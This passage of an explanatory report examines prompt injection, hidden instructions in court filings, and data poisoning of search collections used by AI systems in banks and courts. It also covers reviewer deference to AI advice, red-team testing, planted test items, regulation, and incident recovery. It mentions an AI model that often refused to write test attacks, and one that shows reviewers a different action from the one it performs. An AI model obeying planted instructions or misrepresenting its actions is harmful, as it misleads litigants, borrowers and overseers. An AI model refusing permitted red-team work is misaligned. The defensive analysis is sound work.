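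The effect on the general public can be much larger. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people hard questions designed to make the AI's advice wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the advice cut correct answers from 27 to 9 percent and "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 percent, while confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made people follow the advice less, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

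Professionals also defer when there is no clear error to catch. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work on a dataset with an AI agent. On each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An attacker who could tilt an agent's advice could therefore sometimes sway reviewers without making the advice wrong. Reviewers' written reasons might not reveal the influence, so the system should also record the agent's advice.

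Recording their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice can help reviewers resist misleading advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) compared trainee teachers who did this with others who saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, the first group's odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high, and their odds of copying the bad advice in full were 0.40 times as high. If the second group had copied it in half of their answers, the first group would have copied it in about 29 percent. When the advice was good, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

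The same practice seems sensible for judges, because studies listed in *Man and machine* (2026) indicate that they are prone to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first figure they see. In a field experiment, loan officers also made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations (Arizona State University, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

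The largest court experiment can't show whether judges catch bad advice. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. They estimate that the assistant with specific training raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3 percent in a typical district. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the quality of ordinary rulings didn't suffer. But a litigant who doesn't know that a summary left out a key document has no reason to appeal on that ground.

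### Whether human review is a security control

Brauchler (2026), in *AI Security in Financial Services*, argues that human review alone is not a security control. Reviewers can't reject instructions they can't see, such as those hidden in white space or unusual characters, and in busy departments they are unlikely to notice subtle manipulation. Some screens show the reviewer one action while the model performs another. Brauchler wants business rules and approval requirements to work independently of the model's recommendation. His employer, NCC Group, sells security testing, but his point about hidden instructions is hard to dispute.

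Human review works much better when reviewers can check the evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that review claims against debtors who never responded. The assistant first extracts quotations from the filing. Ordinary software then searches the original for each quotation and discards any it can't find, and the model writes its recommendation from the rest. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

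In a simulation with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 5.6 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. They caught 87 of 105 defects across all the legal requirements, compared with 81 for students without it. They caught more missing or inconsistent items on some checks and slightly fewer on others, and they rejected fewer valid claims. But the assistant's mistakes arose naturally, so the study doesn't show how the students would have done against an attacker.

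People reviewing without AI can also miss major defects. Researchers examined 100 requests for default judgment at a California court and found major defects in six that should have led to rejection. The court had rejected none of the 100 on the requirements the researchers checked.

Both sides of this argument can be right because they describe different kinds of review. Source links help reviewers catch false statements, and displaying suspicious passages helps them catch hidden text. Neither stops an unauthorised payment as reliably as a hard limit. A court also can't judge its review process by whether the public trusts that process. In experiments with 7,651 people, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that even minimal human review of an algorithm's recommendation removed the overall gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and human judges.

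### A reviewer who reads only the summary

In an invented example, attackers send a court 1,000 filings with hidden instructions. The filter stops 900, and the other 100 produce biased summaries. Ten of these summaries contain something obviously odd, such as a recommendation the tool is not supposed to make, while 90 read well but leave out important evidence. The catch rates below are also invented.

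| What the reviewer sees | Oddities caught (of 10) | Omissions caught (of 90) | Biased summaries that remain | Minutes per filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 5 | 0 | 95 | 2 |
| Summary, cited pages and a list of uncited pages | 8 | 45 | 47 | 8 |
| The same, plus suspicious passages and the filter's log | 9 | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| The whole filing, before the summary | 10 | 81 | 9 | 40 |

A reviewer who reads only the summary raises the share of attacks stopped from 90 to just 90.5 percent. However careful, the reviewer catches no omissions, because the missing evidence is never in the summary. A manager who had tested the same reviewer on obvious errors might report a catch rate of 50 percent and wrongly expect only 50 biased summaries to remain.

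Reviewing the extra information takes nine minutes per filing instead of two, which adds about 58 hours of work a day for a court that receives 500 filings daily. The court might use the fuller review only for filings that the software has flagged and for a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because it could catch attacks that the software missed.

### When to test

Before release, the organisation should set its pass marks for attack success, false positives and performance on ordinary work, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It should then give testers, including some from outside the organisation, a full description of the defences and a fixed amount of time to beat them. If an AI model writes the attacks, someone should check that it makes a real attempt. In the AppWorld test, attacks by GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded only 29 percent of the time because the model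 often refused to write them. A person should also check a sample of the scores, since a model that grades attacks can make mistakes or be fooled.

The tests should be repeated after every change to the model, its instructions, its tools, the search collection or the software that extracts text. Rerunning the old test cases shows whether something that used to work has broken. But developers gradually tune a defence to the cases they know, so each round also needs new attacks and a few cases that the developers never see. The need to retest after every change is another reason to insist on a fixed version of a vendor's model.

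Between these rounds, the organisation can plant known false items in routine work, much as airport security inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. A court might give its clerks invented appeals that contain hidden instructions, and a bank might add loan files with forged payslips. The items should never involve real parties. Ordinary software must stop them before they lead to a ruling or payment. It must then remove them from the search collection, saved notes and future training data, where they could poison the system.

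Planting more items gives a more precise estimate of how many reviewers catch. If they catch 7 of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 40 and 89 percent. If they catch 45 of 60, the range narrows to about 63 to 84 percent. Managers should use the results to improve the screens and workloads rather than to punish reviewers, who may start flagging everything if they fear punishment.

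Planted items can also help estimate how many real attacks get through. If reviewers catch 75 percent of the planted items and find 12 real attacks in the same period, there were probably about 16 real attacks, of which they missed about 4. This works only if the planted items are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so testers should update them as they learn of new attacks.

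## Meeting legal duties and recovering from an incident

Tests and planted items give a bank or court a rough idea of how many attacks it misses. When it discovers a real attack, it may have only hours to report it, and then has to find and correct the decisions that relied on the false data. The law has fairly detailed rules for reporting but few for correcting decisions.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is unusually explicit about manipulated data. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and able to resist outsiders who try to change their output. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. The article doesn't mention search collections or prompt injection, though its general wording probably covers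 both. That wording is harder to apply to a false press release, because the system processes the release as its designers intended.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that detect financial fraud. Another covers systems that help judicial authorities research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Company credit scores, trading systems and law firms' own research tools are not on the list. The Act also exempts some tools that only do preparatory work. A vendor might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises documents for a court, even though an omission from a summary can change the outcome of a case.

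These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the new date for Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 15. It isn't clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

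### Rules and guidance for banks and courts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, brokers, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers computer systems in general, including AI, and repeatedly refers to data integrity. For recovery, DORA is more useful than anything in the AI Act. After an incident, a firm must check and reconcile its data to make sure it is intact. Its contracts with technology vendors must also include help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand.

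US regulators have moved toward lighter guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to test their models, monitor their results and have independent experts challenge the models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance discusses data quality but not deliberate tampering.

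It also excludes generative AI and agents, so it does not cover most of the systems that prompt injection and collection poisoning affect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

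New York's cybersecurity regulation requires the financial firms it covers to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their systems. In October 2024, the state's Department of Financial Services issued a letter explaining how to apply the regulation to AI. The letter added no new requirements, according to Intelligize's *Cybersecurity Threats to Financial Services Emerge with Growth of AI*. The department highlighted the threats of social engineering with AI, faster cyberattacks, theft of private information and weaknesses at suppliers, but not the threat of false data being fed to a firm's own AI.

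The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all forms of AI at all financial institutions, according to Tan (2026), *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Firms should have oversight and risk management in place by October 2027, and controls over the whole life of each system a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The consultation draft listed prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks (Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025)). Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS can count it against a firm in its assessments. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

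Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 binds the courts that the National Council of Justice oversees. It took effect in July 2025 and requires courts to register their AI systems, classify them by risk, protect data from unauthorised modification and keep judges in charge of decisions. Tools that assess evidence or apply precedents to the facts count as high-risk, while those that draft text under a judge's supervision generally count as low-risk. The Council's later note on hidden commands is only a recommendation.

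| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | From when | Binding? | Integrity of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk AI, including consumer credit scoring and judicial tools | Accuracy, robustness and security | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for older public-sector systems | Yes | Names data poisoning and evasion |
| DORA | Most EU financial firms | Risk controls, backups, reports, vendor contracts | 17 January 2025 | Yes | Named |
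| New York cybersecurity regulation | Firms that the state's financial regulator licenses | Security programme, audit records, reports | 2017; last amendments took effect November 2025 | Yes | Named |
| New York AI letter | The same firms | Applying the regulation to AI | 16 October 2024 | No | Implied |
| US model risk guidance | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Testing and monitoring of non-generative models | 17 April 2026 | No | Implied by data quality |
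| Singapore AI guidelines | All financial institutions | Oversight, then life-cycle controls | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | No | Draft named data poisoning |
| Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 | Courts under the Council | Registration, risk classes, human supervision | July 2025 | Yes | Named |

### Reporting deadlines

One incident can start several clocks at once, and they don't all start from the same event.

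| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Singapore's technology risk notice for banks | 1 hour after discovering a serious incident; report on the cause within 14 days |
| DORA | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it; update 72 hours after the first report; final report a month after the update |
| US federal bank regulators | 36 hours after the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred |
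| New York cybersecurity regulation | 72 hours after the firm determines that an incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach |
| Brazilian data protection rules | 3 working days after learning that a serious incident affected personal data |
| EU AI Act | Usually 15 days after the developer becomes aware of a serious incident |

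The AI Act's deadline will have little practical effect on credit and court systems until its high-risk rules start in December 2027.

An incident involving manipulated data can easily fall below these thresholds. The US rule counts harm to integrity as a security incident, but a bank has to report it only if it seriously disrupts the bank's operations or is likely to. Sixty wrongly approved loans wouldn't do that. The GDPR treats unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach even if nobody steals it, but a public ruling on how to calculate income usually contains no personal data about the borrowers it affects. A lender could therefore meet every deadline in the table without telling anyone that it had relied on a false ruling.

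### A recovery procedure

The first hours after a discovery matter a great deal, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence needed later.

1. Stop automated action. The operator uses the system's stop switch, holds pending payments and orders, and moves urgent work to people.
2. Preserve evidence. Before repairing anything, staff copy the false document, the search index, the logs, the agent's saved notes and the exact version of the model, and record a hash of each copy.
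3. Find when the data changed. Investigators compare backups and logs, and check the index and summaries separately from the stored document.
4. Restore a trusted version from a copy the attacker couldn't reach, then rebuild everything derived from it.
5. List every decision that used the false data, including later decisions that relied on those decisions. If a fraud model has since trained on the results, its decisions belong on the list too.
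6. Rerun those decisions with the original inputs, model and settings, replacing only the false item.
7. Correct or reopen the decisions that change, and tell the people affected.

A court can rerun an AI draft using the genuine ruling. If the new draft differs, a second judge should ideally read the case without seeing either draft, because the first judge may stay close to the original conclusion.

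### Why logs need the version of each document

In an invented example, a lender's AI assistant applies a regulator's ruling that overtime pay counts as income only if the applicant has earned it for at least 12 months. On Wednesday 10 June, someone deletes one digit from the stored copy, which now says 2 months. The search index picks up the altered text at its weekly rebuild on Sunday 14 June. On Tuesday 30 June, an employee notices the error and restores the stored copy, but leaves the assistant running. The index continues to supply the false text until the next rebuild, on Sunday 5 July.

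The lender decides 200 applications each working day and uses the ruling in 36 of them. Unless its logs show otherwise, the lender assumes that it used the false text the whole time the stored file was wrong, from 10 to 30 June.

| What the logs record | Decisions to rerun | Affected decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 3,000 | 108 |
| The name of each document | 540 | 108 |
| The version of each document | 540 | 0 |

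If each decision takes ten minutes to check, recording names cuts the work from 500 hours to 90. But the lender still checks 108 decisions from 10 to 12 June that used the genuine text, and misses 108 from 1 to 3 July that used the false one. The two errors cancel out, so the total of 540 looks right. The lender can tell which text the model received only if it also records the version.

Suppose the lender reruns the correct set of 540 decisions, once with the genuine ruling and once with the false one. With the genuine ruling, 60 approvals become refusals, and with the false ruling all 60 are approved again. Another 9 decisions come out differently even with the same false text, because the model's answers vary, so a person has to decide them. At the same rate of 60 wrong approvals in 540 decisions, the 108 decisions that the other logs miss would include 12 wrong approvals.

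Recording passage versions takes little storage. If the assistant reads 20 passages for each application, their hashes take up 640 bytes, or about 32 megabytes a year for 50,000 decisions. The lender also has to keep the old versions of the passages. For a proper rerun, the log should also record the model version, its instructions and settings, the output, and the reviewer's decision.

Neither the AI Act nor New York's regulation expressly requires a lender to record which version of a ruling its assistant read. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies which reference data to record only for certain biometric systems. Firms must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is often too short for lending because a bad loan may not default for a year or more. New York's regulation requires larger firms to keep, for five years, records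 that can be used to reconstruct important transactions.

### What makes reopening hard

In the example, suppose the lender has already paid out 45 of the 60 wrongly approved loans. It may be able to stop the other 15. If the 45 are mortgages, EU law doesn't let the lender cancel them on the grounds that its own credit assessment was wrong, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. That is fair to borrowers who did nothing wrong, but it leaves the lender with the risk. The lender can still check whether borrowers can afford the payments and offer easier terms to those who can't.

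If the altered ruling had caused 60 refusals instead, those applicants might have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost a house they wanted to buy. They would have received a reason for the refusal, but probably would not have known that the ruling behind it was false. DORA requires firms to tell clients about a major incident that affects their financial interests, but this one might not qualify as major. In that case, the lender would have to contact the applicants on its own initiative, and a new assessment might come too late to help them.

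Courts protect final judgments because people need to rely on them. In US federal courts, a party generally has one year to seek relief based on a mistake, new evidence or the other side's fraud, though there is no fixed limit for fraud on the court. In Brazil, the usual limit for an action to undo a final judgment is two years. An altered precedent doesn't clearly fit these grounds, because it misstates the law rather than the facts of the case. If the attacker had access to the archive for years, as in the US breach, the deadline might pass before anyone noticed the alteration.

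Completed trades are often even harder to undo. US exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but traders usually have to ask within 30 minutes. A sale prompted by false news may not qualify, because it may take place at the normal market price. After Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault caused a cryptocurrency exchange's software to carry out trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them the next day. Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that the exchange had no right to reverse them, because its own terms made filled orders irreversible.

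Vendors may also hold the only useful logs. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that a vendor might withhold its code, data or methods from a bank. In Singapore, financial institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties supply, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), but being accountable doesn't help them recover records that a vendor has deleted. A bank or court should contract for daily copies of the logs and test early whether it can reconstruct a decision from them.

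### Who bears the loss

No court appears to have decided a case in which an attacker's false data misled an AI system and both the vendor and the organisation using it were at fault. A fairly close parallel is *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*, a US case between two car dealers. Hackers got into the seller's email and sent the buyer false payment instructions for 20 vehicles, and the buyer paid the hackers about $736,000. In 2018, a federal appeals court sent the case back for trial to determine which dealer had been in the better position to prevent the fraud, and said the loss could be divided if both had been careless.

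A court could treat a software vendor and its customer the same way, but their contract may change how much of the loss each bears. Suppose an attack costs a bank $1 million and a court finds the vendor 60 percent responsible. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $100,000, the bank bears $900,000. The attacker is also liable, but is often impossible to find or unable to pay. The Brazilian lawyers who hid commands in filings were easier to pursue because they had signed the filings.

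Customers can usually seek compensation first from the organisation they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were only C$650.88, and nobody had attacked the chatbot, but the reasoning would apply naturally to a bank whose automated adviser repeats false information planted by an attacker.

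Vendors can face claims as well. In 2024, a US judge let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, but the judge didn't find Workday liable. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision itself when a lender relies heavily on its score, so the agency can't leave every data protection duty to the lender. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they don't provide compensation for purely financial losses such as the cost of a refused loan.

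Legislation can decide who bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank isn't normally liable for carrying out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most such victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. It is unclear how either rule would apply if the fraudster tricked the customer's AI agent instead.

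### Advice on AI that finds software flaws

AI finds software flaws quickly, which has made it easier to break into the servers that hold rulings and logs. In response, FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share warnings about cyberattacks, published *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* on 19 April 2026. FS-ISAC warned that established ways of managing software flaws "no longer hold", because attackers can now quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack.

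Its most urgent advice is to fix known flaws within days instead of weeks, starting with systems that face the internet. Firms should assume that attackers will soon exploit any flaw, replace software that no longer gets updates, and keep a current list of their systems and suppliers. They should also separate systems so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest, and prepare automatic responses such as isolating a server or cancelling stolen credentials. Business managers and the board should share responsibility for fast repairs.

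The advisory deals with flaws in software rather than false data, and a bank should take care in applying some of its advice where AI makes decisions. FS-ISAC recommends automated testing of every change, but a bank would have to add its own tests for hidden text and false documents. A bank should also keep the old software, or it may be unable to rerun last month's decisions. If automatic containment wipes or rebuilds a server before anyone copies its logs, the bank may stop the attacker but never find out which records changed.

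FS-ISAC advises firms to wait before adopting new open-source software or models, so that others have time to find problems. This is sensible for new products but could be harmful if staff also delayed urgent fixes. FS-ISAC also recommends using AI to sort and respond to security alerts, with human oversight. This AI may read text that an attacker wrote, such as a file name or an email subject, so it needs the same hard limits as any other agent.

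The advisory also urges firms to share what they learn. Sharing could help protect against planted documents as well as software flaws, because several banks may copy the same website. If one of them publishes the hash of a forged ruling, the others can search their collections and logs for exact copies within minutes.
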